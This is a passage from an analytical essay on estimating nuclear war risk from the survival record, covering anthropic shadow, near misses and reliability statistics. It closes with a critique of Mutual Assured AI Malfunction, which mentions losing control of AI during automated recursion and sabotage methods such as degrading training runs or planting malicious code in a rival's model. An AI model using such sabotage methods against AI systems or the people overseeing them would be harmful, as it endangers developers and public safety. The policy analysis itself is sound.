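If a war left half as many observers, the evidence for an annual risk of 0.07 percent over one of 1 percent would weaken from 1.9:1 to about 1.5:1. The record would still be strong evidence against very high rates. At 10 percent a year, an observer's chance of seeing no war would rise only from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 890. Even if war left only one observer in twenty, the record would rule out rates above about 8 percent a year, but it would no longer help much in choosing between 1 percent and 0.07 percent.

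The shadow barely affects the evidence about smaller nuclear wars. If India and Pakistan had exchanged a few warheads, or the Soviet torpedo of 1962 had gone off at sea and the crisis had ended there, nearly everyone alive today would still exist and would know about it. With *s* close to 1, the discount disappears, and the absence of any nuclear use in war since 1945 is almost unfiltered evidence about limited use. That absence is also evidence about large wars, because many of the routes to one begin with a single weapon. If the risk of full-scale war had been very high, there would probably have been a few smaller uses that stopped short of it.

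### How to count observers

The discount in the table applies only if we reject the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives each hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it would produce. With *s* at 50 percent, a total war risk of 50 percent leaves on average 75 percent of the possible observers, and a total risk of 5 percent leaves 97.5 percent. Multiplying these weights by the chances of seeing no war, 67 and 97 percent, gives 50 and 95 percent, the same chances as without selection. The evidence for the lower risk therefore returns to 1.9 to 1.

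Many philosophers dislike this rule because it favours theories that fill the universe with people, before any evidence is considered. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (the "SSA" of the title above), each of us should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. This generally does not bring the shadow back in a single world, because either a war happens and all the survivors know of it, or no war happens and everyone sees peace. The chance of seeing peace is therefore 1 − *P*.

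A large universe doesn't necessarily change this. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* mentions one with 100 worlds where nuclear risk is low and 100 where it is high. If the risks are 5 and 50 percent, about 95 of the low-risk worlds and 50 of the high-risk ones will be at peace, so someone in a peaceful world is again 1.9 times as likely to live in a low-risk world as in a high-risk one. The discount appears if many parallel histories all share one unknown level of risk and we sample only from people alive at this date. Both assumptions are possible, but neither is based on anything known about nuclear weapons.

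Thomas doesn't rely on the self-indication assumption. He starts from the principle that people in normal situations should match their beliefs to known chances, so that a coin with a 50 percent chance of heads gets 50 percent confidence. This principle is open to dispute when the outcome affects how many people exist. Suppose Jacob thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100, and doesn't yet know which of them he is. Learning that he is Jacob makes the smaller world ten times as likely as the larger, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the smaller world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger. If a coin toss had decided the population size, Jacob could match his confidence to the known chance before or after learning who he is, but not both, unless he also counts his own existence as evidence. Thomas chooses to match it afterwards, because ordinary reasoning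 about coins shouldn't depend on what somebody with no idea who he was would think. He acknowledges that this will be controversial. It seems the better choice, because the alternative would disturb our reasoning about every chance event that affects population, including ordinary ones.

Some people who say that survival proves nothing may mean something more reasonable. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that the real disagreement is about how confident we were about the risk beforehand. The blogger imagines dinner guests who must each fire a revolver at their own head. If every revolver is either fully loaded or empty, a guest who survives knows that his is empty, but if all of them have bullets in half their chambers, he learns nothing new about his gun by surviving. The same reasoning applies to drawing coloured marbles from a bag, where no one's life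 is at stake.

Dynomight then takes someone who, after the Cuban missile crisis, thought that such a crisis would happen about four times a century and had a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, which makes an annual risk of 1 percent. After sixty-two years without a nuclear war, that estimate should fall to about 0.64 percent if it was vague, so that anything from zero to 5 percent seemed possible, but only to 0.99 percent if the person was almost certain of it. Near-certainty is hard to justify, since the men who managed the crisis disagreed so widely about its danger. The years without war should therefore lower the estimate, but only by about a third.

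### Security systems that failed

A different selection problem arises when people cite nuclear deterrence as proof that deliberate security arrangements work. An example that Thomas uses for another purpose fits this problem. David looks for ten 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because he would have found such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence.

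Admirers of the European alliance system could have made a similar mistake in 1913. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy stood on one side, and France and Russia, loosely joined by Britain, stood on the other. No two of these powers had fought each other since 1871, and the system had survived crises over Morocco and Bosnia. In the summer of 1914, the assassination of the Austrian heir in Sarajevo led within six weeks to a war involving five of the six. The 42 years without a war had not justified confidence, because a run that long is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 7 percent.

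Arms control between the world wars did not last as long. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and the London treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Five years later Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

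If we judge how often great powers build lasting security arrangements by looking only at nuclear deterrence, we find one success and no failures. When we include the alliances and the naval limits, two of the three arrangements failed. The alliances lasted 20 years, counting from the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894, and the naval treaties lasted 15. With 71 years of nuclear deterrence, that makes two failures in a total of 106 years, or about 2 percent a year.

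The 2 percent figure combines very different kinds of failure, from the outbreak of a world war to the expiry of a treaty, so it doesn't measure the risk of nuclear war. The two added cases were also chosen because they failed, which repeats David's mistake in the opposite direction. Including the Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes and is still in force, would sharply lower the failure rate. A fair sample would follow every such arrangement from its founding, but scholars would first have to agree on which arrangements count.

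The older failures are also compatible with the view that nuclear deterrence works by design. Many leaders in 1914 expected a short war that they could win. Waltz argues that nuclear weapons make this misjudgment difficult, so he could accept every fact about 1914 and still expect deterrence to hold. The comparison shows that a long peace and a series of survived crises can come before a collapse, but not whether the nuclear peace will end that way.

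This bias is smaller than it first appears for nuclear deterrence itself, as opposed to security arrangements in general. Waltz published his case in 1981, when he could not know what would follow, so the 45 years since resemble David's group of young people more than his centenarians. Those years alone put an upper bound of about 6 percent on the annual risk, compared with 4 percent for the whole period. The choice of comparison cases matters much more to anyone designing a new regime, for AI or anything else, because a new regime has no record of its own.

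### Near misses that nobody reported

No government could have hidden a nuclear war, so the count of zero wars is complete, but the count of near misses is incomplete. Arkhipov's part in the 1962 submarine incident, for example, did not become public for forty years, and China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have disclosed much less than the United States. These gaps affect any estimate that adds up the danger of individual incidents, but not the survival formula, which needs only the number of years without a war.

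Keeping incidents secret makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose the public knows of ten incidents, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. Together they carried a risk of about 10 percent. If another ten equally dangerous incidents remain secret, the total risk was about 18 percent.

But dramatic incidents also get more publicity, which can make the record look more dangerous than it was. Far more people have heard of Petrov than of the false combat alert of the mid-1970s, which almost every Soviet command centre ignored. Many alarms probably ended even sooner, with an operator checking a second screen and logging the alarm. Multiplying the danger of the famous incidents by the total number of alarms will therefore give too high a figure. Later details can also move an estimate in either direction. The story of the torpedo made 1962 look more dangerous, while Podvig's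 research on Soviet launch procedures made 1983 look less dangerous than it does in popular accounts.

Survival also limits how dangerous the undiscovered incidents could have been. If every near miss had an independent 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving ten would have been about 6 percent, and the chance of surviving twenty about 0.3 percent. Finding ten more in the archives would therefore raise the count but also give us a reason to lower our estimate of how dangerous each near miss was. How far these effects cancel depends on what near misses prove, which people also dispute for other reasons.

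On balance, the gaps probably make risk estimates based on incidents too low, because governments have most reason to conceal the incidents that came closest to disaster. The bias should be smaller in Hellman's calculation than in one based on false alarms, because he counts major crises, and a confrontation on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis is hard to keep secret. Missing information can still affect his judgment of how likely such a crisis was to end in war.

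### Pelopidas's survivability bias

Pelopidas writes of a "survivability bias" in nuclear scholarship, which is different from survivorship bias. He seems to mean the assumption that humanity would outlive a nuclear war, so somebody would always be left to study it and do better next time. The political scientists Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert developed the idea of protean power, which comes from improvising under uncertainty. Pelopidas welcomes the room this idea makes for the limits of control and knowledge, but he thinks it perpetuates the bias.

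Survivability bias concerns what would happen in a war that hasn't taken place, whereas correcting for missing observers, comparison cases or secret incidents changes our view of the past. It still matters for the anthropic shadow, because the table depends on *s*, and nobody has observed the after-effects of a war fought with thousands of warheads. If such a war would leave almost no one, anyone who pools observers across histories should use the bottom rows of the table for full-scale war, and the quiet record would be only weak evidence about it. On Thomas's reasoning, the record would keep its full weight as evidence whatever the value of *s*.

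The assumption also affects how much risk people will accept. Someone who expects humanity to recover from a nuclear war may tolerate a 0.1 percent annual risk of one for the benefits of deterrence. Someone who thinks the same war could end humanity has reason to reject that risk, even if both infer the same probabilities from the historical record.

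## Can one survived history validate a design?

Engineers who certify airliner software also have to judge a system that must almost never fail, usually before anyone has seen it fail. The most commonly quoted standard for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that no feasible amount of failure-free running can show that a program meets such a standard. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Much of their reasoning applies to any system with a clean record, including nuclear deterrence.

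### What 71 quiet years can prove

Suppose a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing and its unknown failure rate is constant. Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester who started with no opinion about the rate should put its chance of running for a further time *t* without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the odds of another thousand are even. By the same formula, 71 years without a nuclear war give even odds of 71 more, and about a 7 percent chance of a thousand more.

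Showing that the risk is low takes much longer. At an annual risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding war falls to 5 percent only after about 3,000 years, so it would take a war-free record of that length to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is lower. A record starting in 1955 would be long enough around the year 4950. Today, someone who started out treating every rate as equally likely should be only about 7 percent confident that the annual risk is below 0.1 percent.

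Anyone more confident than that must have other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula includes the tester's prior belief, which in the simplest form counts as a number of extra quiet years. Someone who now gives even odds of avoiding nuclear war for another thousand years must have given even odds of avoiding it for 929 years in 1955, so the record has added only 71. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs that have a scientific foundation, and a follower of Waltz could say that his argument about fear provides one. This is legitimate, but nearly all the confidence then comes from the argument.

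Engineers can shorten a test by running many copies at once. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the average wait for a first failure is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. There was only one Cold War. War games are the nearest substitute, and Hellman cites one that General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described in 2018 as ending in global nuclear war. But the players in a war game know that nobody will die. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe a similar trade-off in software. Cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is whether the simulation and the checks on its answers can be trusted. They found that their basic message from 1993 still held.

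The nuclear system has also changed over those 71 years, so the system that exists today has a much shorter record. Engineers who repair a program need a long faultless run afterwards, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Washington and Moscow had no hotline until 1963, several more states have acquired the bomb since then, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

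A defender of the design verdict might reply that a war requires several safeguards to fail at once, but how much protection this gives depends on whether they fail independently. If deterrence, norms and institutions each failed independently in one serious crisis out of ten, all three would fail together in one out of a thousand. Software engineers had hoped for a similar gain from having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote on each output. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions through a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. A nuclear crisis is likewise hard for every safeguard, because the same fear and haste can defeat deterrence, weaken a norm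 against first use and make a hotline message easy to misread. If the three safeguards always failed together, all of them would fail in one serious crisis out of ten.

A record without joint failures is weak evidence that redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider program versions that fail together a thousand times as often as independence implies, and calculate that a 100-year test would most likely still produce no joint failure.

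If deterrence makes nuclear war impossible, it has no failure rate to measure. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article allows for this kind of possibility, since it treats good engineering practice as evidence that a program may have no faults at all. Years without nuclear war slightly support the idea that such a war is impossible. If someone in 1955 gave that idea a 10 percent chance of being true, and otherwise expected a 1 percent annual risk of war, 71 years without one should raise that chance to about 18 percent. But anyone who claims that a system is perfect has to explain its partial failures.

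### Concorde

Until July 2000, no Concorde had had a fatal crash, and by that measure it was the safest airliner. Then a single crash made it statistically the most dangerous, because it had made so few flights. Hellman breaks the accident into four steps: a tire struck debris on the runway and blew out, the exploding tire ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down.

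Concordes had already been through the first two steps many times. Their tires failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks that such an analysis might well have grounded the fleet.

Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the right warning. An article that Hellman quotes lists several besides the tires: Air France found cracks in the wings of four of its six Concordes the day before the crash, aircraft had lost parts of their rudders in flight, and the engines had 152 known problems, 55 of them "significant risks". The tires stood out because engineers could compare them with those of thousands of ordinary airliners. Nobody can make such a precise comparison for nuclear deterrence. Still, Concorde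 had a perfect safety record for 24 years of passenger flights despite a serious hazard that its operators could have measured.

### Robust or lucky?

A clean record can still help distinguish between two specific possibilities. Suppose the nuclear system is either robust, with a 0.1 percent annual risk of nuclear war, or lucky, with a 2 percent annual risk, and that the two seemed equally likely in 1955. A robust system has a 93 percent chance of getting through 71 years without a war, and a lucky one has a 24 percent chance. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the system is robust is now 0.93/(0.93 + 0.24), or about 80 percent.

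That is a substantial change, but a 20 percent chance remains that the system is lucky. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk for the next year is about 0.5 percent, and more than four fifths of it comes from that 20 percent chance. These figures depend on the starting odds and on how dangerous a lucky system would be. The table shows the probability that the system is robust after 71 quiet years.

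| Annual risk if lucky | Starting at 10% robust | Starting at 50% robust | Starting at 90% robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 66% | 94% |
| 2% | 30% | 80% | 97% |
| 4% | 65% | 94% | 99% |

Someone who began with strong doubts about the system and agrees with Hellman that the risk is near 1 percent can reasonably keep most of those doubts.

Even the 80 percent covers everything that could have kept the risk low, so it is not the probability that design did. The political scientist John Mueller, for instance, has argued that the great powers did not want another world war after 1945 and would probably have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the risk was low mostly for reasons other than nuclear deterrence.

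Suppose we divide the original 50 percent for a robust system equally among deterrence, norms, institutions and Mueller's explanation, so that each starts at 12.5 percent, and all four imply an annual risk of 0.1 percent. After 71 years of survival, the probability of each is just under 20 percent, and that of the lucky system is just over 20. Survival has raised all four explanations by the same factor, so it gives no reason to prefer any one of them. It can favour one over another only if they imply different chances of survival, and small differences hardly change the odds. If institutions alone would have left a risk of 0.3 percent a year and deterrence alone 0.1 percent, the 71-year record would favour deterrence by only 1.15 to 1.

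Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, objects that the usual histories assume that the way leaders practised deterrence prevented war. She also describes how defenders of deterrence explain away contrary evidence. In February 2022, Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on alert, which many people took as a warning to NATO not to interfere in Ukraine. NATO sent no troops, so some count the threat as a success. But NATO members sent Ukraine increasingly sophisticated weapons, which Weiner counts as a failure of the threat. If defenders can decide afterwards what a threat was meant to prevent, no outcome will count against deterrence.

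### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Evidence favors one explanation over its rivals only if that explanation predicts something they do not. Records of what leaders said in private can provide such evidence. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, according to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953. This is good evidence for Tannenwald's norm, because both men wanted to be free to use atomic weapons and saw the taboo as an obstacle.

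Documents can also change how much of survival historians attribute to design and how much to luck. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), early accounts of the 1962 crisis, mostly by Kennedy's admirers and insiders, described an American victory through brilliant crisis management. Later research describes a dangerous draw, reached only after misconceptions, miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck.

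Comparing periods and rivalries does not easily show what prevented nuclear war. If institutions kept the peace between Washington and Moscow, the years before the hotline should have been more dangerous than those after it, and the worst crisis, in 1962, did come before it. But both sides also built forces that could survive an attack during the 1960s, so deterrence predicts the same pattern. Other rivalries separate the two causes better. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969, and when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, an operator in Beijing refused to connect him. Neither side used a nuclear weapon, so a working hotline was not necessary in that crisis. Mutual assured destruction is a poor explanation too, because China's arsenal was then so small.

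Theories of deterrence also predict how states behave short of war. The theory of the *nuclear revolution* holds that nuclear weapons transformed international politics. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), its advocates hold that they suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews four recent books, by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which find that nuclear-armed states, especially the United States, have kept competing in ways the theory does not predict. This finding weakens the broad theory but is consistent with the narrower claim that fear prevents all-out war.

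Attacks on nuclear-armed states test deterrence more directly. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when most analysts believe it already had the bomb. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Ukraine, resisting Russia's invasion, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. None of these attackers had nuclear weapons, so their attacks contradict the idea that a nuclear arsenal automatically frightens an opponent into caution. Israel, Britain and Russia did not use their nuclear weapons, although the attackers could not have replied in kind. Fear of nuclear retaliation is therefore a poor explanation for that restraint. Better explanations are a norm against nuclear use or, more simply, the possibility that nuclear weapons would have been of little military use.

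A defender of deterrence can answer that none of the attackers was trying to destroy the state it attacked. Egypt and Syria, for example, wanted back the territory they had lost in 1967. The narrower claim, that nuclear weapons deter only threats to a state's existence, is plausible. But people who adopt it because of these wars should test it on different wars.

Failed forecasts of disaster provide some evidence too. In December 1960, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists that, unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear arms, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. He reasoned statistically that if enough states make enough bombs, a few will explode through accident, folly or madness. He also expected China to have the bomb within six years, and it tested one in 1964. But by the end of 1970 there had been no nuclear attack and no accidental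 nuclear explosion.

The combined American and Soviet arsenals were much larger in 1970 than in 1960, so it is a weak defence of Snow's conditional forecast to say that the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly met his condition. The forecast's failure counts against any theory that the number of weapons alone makes an explosion inevitable. It doesn't provide new evidence about the annual risk, because the years without an explosion are already in the survival record. It also refutes only his certainty, since a forecast of a one-in-five chance would have been consistent with no explosion by 1970.

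### Two readings of near misses

Near misses show how the system behaves under strain, but scholars interpret them in opposite ways. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complicated.

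One of Sagan's cases took place on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors heard the signal to take off. They were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

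Sagan sees a safeguard that created a danger and an escape that nobody had planned. High-reliability theorists, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, credit the good records of such organizations to backups, constant training and a willingness to let people on the spot decide. They would instead see an officer who notices a mistake and stops the aircraft as a backup that worked. The interceptors could also have been recalled by radio, and there were no Soviet bombers for them to shoot at.

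Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since 1945 came close to causing a nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, more cautiously suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

Pelopidas attributes the same history to luck and thinks the reassuring reading is itself dangerous. *The unbearable lightness of luck* describes overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons as a hazard and finds that some of the sources of this overconfidence are particularly acute in France. In *Remembering the Cuban missile crisis, with humility*, Pelopidas warns that the way people commemorate 1962 could recreate the overconfidence of that year's leaders, who believed they knew enough to manage a nuclear crisis. Lebow (2023) uses counterfactuals, careful reconstructions of what else could have happened, to argue in *Facing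 Nuclear War* that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume.

Pelopidas's warning is sensible, because commanders who expect every false alarm to end well have less reason to check their systems for faults. But a government that attributed every escape to luck might abandon the procedures that were responsible for some of those escapes.

Counting the near misses doesn't settle the argument. Suppose ten incidents since 1955 got as far as the last safeguard, which held every time. By Laplace's rule, which Littlewood and Strigini also use for unbroken runs of success, the safeguard has a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time. Ten incidents in 71 years at those odds make an annual risk of about 1.2 percent. Forty incidents would raise it only to 1.3 percent, because each added incident is also another success for the last safeguard. Both figures are close to the 1.4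 percent that the same rule gives if we count only the 71 years without nuclear war. To learn more, we have to look at how each incident ended.

It matters whether the system stopped the incident in the way it was designed to. Chatham House credits several escapes to individuals who often disobeyed protocol, and Unal (2022) cites earlier research finding that human judgment frequently averted incidents caused by "sloppy practices". If commanders selected and trained officers to question their instruments, and backed them when they did, the officers' judgment was part of the design. If the officers had to break the rules and suffered for it afterwards, Pelopidas has the better explanation.

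It also matters how many safeguards were left and how reliable they were. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Weiner writes that they probably should have detonated. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Engineers had put the switch there to prevent an explosion, and it did, so the outcome is consistent with either good design or luck. Tests of similar switches under the same stresses could help decide between them. The switch was a good safeguard if such switches fail once in 10,000 accidents like this one, but not if they fail once in four.

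A complete log of incidents would help as well. If each safeguard stops nine in ten incidents that reach it, then about a hundred out of a thousand false alarms should get past the first safeguard, ten past the second and one past the third. Finding that thirty had got past the third would suggest that the safeguards were weak or tended to fail together. No such log is public, though the political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks even a better list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on the risk.

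Repeated incidents can show whether an organization learns. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip produced false warnings twice within a few days. On Sagan's side of the debate, this shows the system failing in a new way soon after the last failure. But each time, officers checked the warning against other sensors and found no attack. These checks are some of the best evidence for Tertrais's reading, because the procedures called for them and they worked for different faults.

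The two readings may therefore each be right about different incidents. Those checks took place in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt a sudden attack. The pilots at Volk Field knew that the country was in a crisis and had every reason to believe the alarm, and what stopped them looks much more like improvisation than design. If most of the risk of nuclear war came from a few crises, as Hellman's estimate for 1962 suggests, the safeguards have their best record in periods when the risk was lower.

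## Does deterrence by sabotage of AI projects inherit the record of nuclear deterrence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper describes this regime as resembling mutual assured destruction (MAD), which its name is meant to recall. If the resemblance is close, the years without nuclear war are some evidence that MAIM would work; otherwise, MAIM needs evidence of its own.

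### The argument for MAIM

A state close to building superintelligence might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other states. Hendrycks and colleagues think either outcome would threaten a rival government's survival, so a rival that learns of the project will try to disable it before it is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, for example, would not reassure Russia. They also think Russia's nuclear arsenal might not protect it, because superintelligent researchers might invent missile defences or cyberweapons that cancel nuclear deterrence.

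The activity they most want to deter is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and build their successors without human help. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. A recursion matters because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one country is three months ahead and automation makes its research ten times faster, while its rival continues at the old pace. After three more months, its lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace. Humans would also have minimal oversight during a recursion, so they would be likely to lose control at that point.

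Hendrycks and Khoja think states could stop such a project because frontier AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A state would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show the rival how serious the state was and give it a chance to back down.

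Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like deterrence by sabotage to emerge whether or not anyone plans it, and most of their proposals aim to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider threatening. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a race. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which could help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre running consumer services.

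### Differences from MAD

The two regimes have a similar name and a similar aim, but they work differently at almost every step.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's society | The rival's AI project, then wider targets |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before superintelligence exists |
| What each side must detect | Missile launches or nuclear explosions | A rival's progress towards automated AI research |
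| Second strike | Essential, so each side protects its weapons | Not part of the threat, which works by disabling the project first |
| Success | No nuclear war, for as long as the weapons exist | No bid for dominance, and no war over one, for some years |

Under MAD, cities are exposed but weapons are protected. MAIM reverses part of this arrangement by requiring AI projects, which are potential weapons, to stay exposed. Each side must be able to disable the other's most important capability by striking first, an ability that nuclear strategists tried to deny both sides. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes a version of this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", since peace in the Cold War came from guaranteed retaliation and from each side's inability to gain by striking first.

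The difference in timing affects how a government should treat an uncertain warning. Suppose that attacking a rival's project would do the government a tenth as much harm as letting the rival succeed. If the attack is certain to work, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds 10 percent. But a government that attacked at that level of confidence would be wrong about the danger nine times out of ten. If the attack has only a one in three chance of working, the threshold rises to 30 percent. More reliable sabotage therefore gives governments more reason to attack on weak evidence.

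A leader with a survivable nuclear force can wait out a weak warning, as Soviet leaders could in 1983. MAIM doesn't provide this protection, because a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act.

MAIM also has a less demanding standard of success. MAD fails if anyone carries out the threat on a large scale, but MAIM could still be working as intended if a state sabotaged a rival's training run. So a MAIM regime would include some hostile acts between nuclear powers even when it was going well.

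### Detecting an automated research programme

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that make MAD effective. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear redline, visible attacks, clear attribution, and an understanding on both sides of all the other features. They consider the remaining three uncertain for MAIM: forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that is very likely to succeed, and weapons that are hard to lose control of.

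Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions apply only to retaliation, which MAIM doesn't need. A developer who expects sabotage may be deterred even if nobody could trace it. This is a fair answer to the point about surviving a first strike, but a weaker one on attribution. The ladder is supposed to show a developer that its rival is growing more alarmed, and an anonymous power failure won't do that if the developer blames criminals or a faulty transformer.

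The checklist also makes MAD look better than it was. Officers could not always tell whether a nuclear attack was under way, as the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 showed. But they knew what to look for and could check one sensor against another. No comparable sensor could show whether a foreign company's AI systems still depend on the people who work with them.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but can be poor guides to AI progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than comparable American ones, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. A government watching only hardware might miss the next such advance. It might also mistakenly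 treat a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service as preparation for superintelligence.

Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and that at least a dozen American developers are working on frontier models, some at several sites. A country that steals a rival's technical documents to check on its progress can also use them to catch up. If each side fears that the other will attack on thin evidence, both have a reason to attack first.

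A redline at full automation would also come very late. *Refining MAIM*, an essay in a series for individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that acceptable automated programming might come only shortly before a decisive military advantage. A government could approach the line gradually, without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Setting the line earlier is difficult because the relevant abilities are general. A model built to write software is also likely to be useful for AI research, and its developers can't reliably predict how good it will be or how much they will improve it after training.

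Inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but according to MIRI, the plan to obtain them is circular. States are supposed to demand transparency by threatening sabotage, yet without transparency they can't tell which project to threaten. They could threaten other assets instead, but that looks more like blackmail and gives the target more reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to respond. If those projections prove wrong, inspections could support earlier redlines with a wider margin. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. *Crucial Considerations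 in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft but is still restrained by the uncertainty.

These examples show that a vague limit can deter, though the critics sometimes write as if it couldn't. But when a power grid fails or a foreign jet crosses a border, the defender can usually tell that something has happened, even if it has not decided how to respond. MAIM lacks this advantage, because governments could disagree about where the limit on automated research is and also about whether anyone has come near it.

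### Whether sabotage would stop or deter a project

Even a government that identified the right project might not be able to stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice interference eventually and restore an earlier copy. Physical sabotage may not do enough damage either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described in the essay, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. These exercises are limited evidence, since the players were improvising, but they illustrate how a stalemate of constant sabotage might look.

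Open attacks could do more damage, but at much greater risk. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the proposal would bring stability and expect the United States and China to watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Restating their case, Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

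It is unclear how many sites an attacker would need to disable. It might be only those capable of a frontier training run, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending such sites would take significant time and effort and make the developer less competitive. Delaney suggests an even easier method. China could insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might no longer trust the model with military tasks. But a developer that expects physical attacks has good reason to spread its computing across more sites, so MAIM might work best before developers take the threat seriously.

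A threat also has to change the rival's decision. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection of Rehman and colleagues that a state loses essentially as much by halting an AI project as by having it sabotaged, because the program ends either way. If so, the state might as well continue. Suppose superintelligence would be worth ten times what the project costs. A government that cared only about the average result would continue unless sabotage had more than a 90 percent chance of success. MIRI allows that a cautious government might stop at a lower chance than that. But a government that feared domination by a rival might continue even at a higher one.

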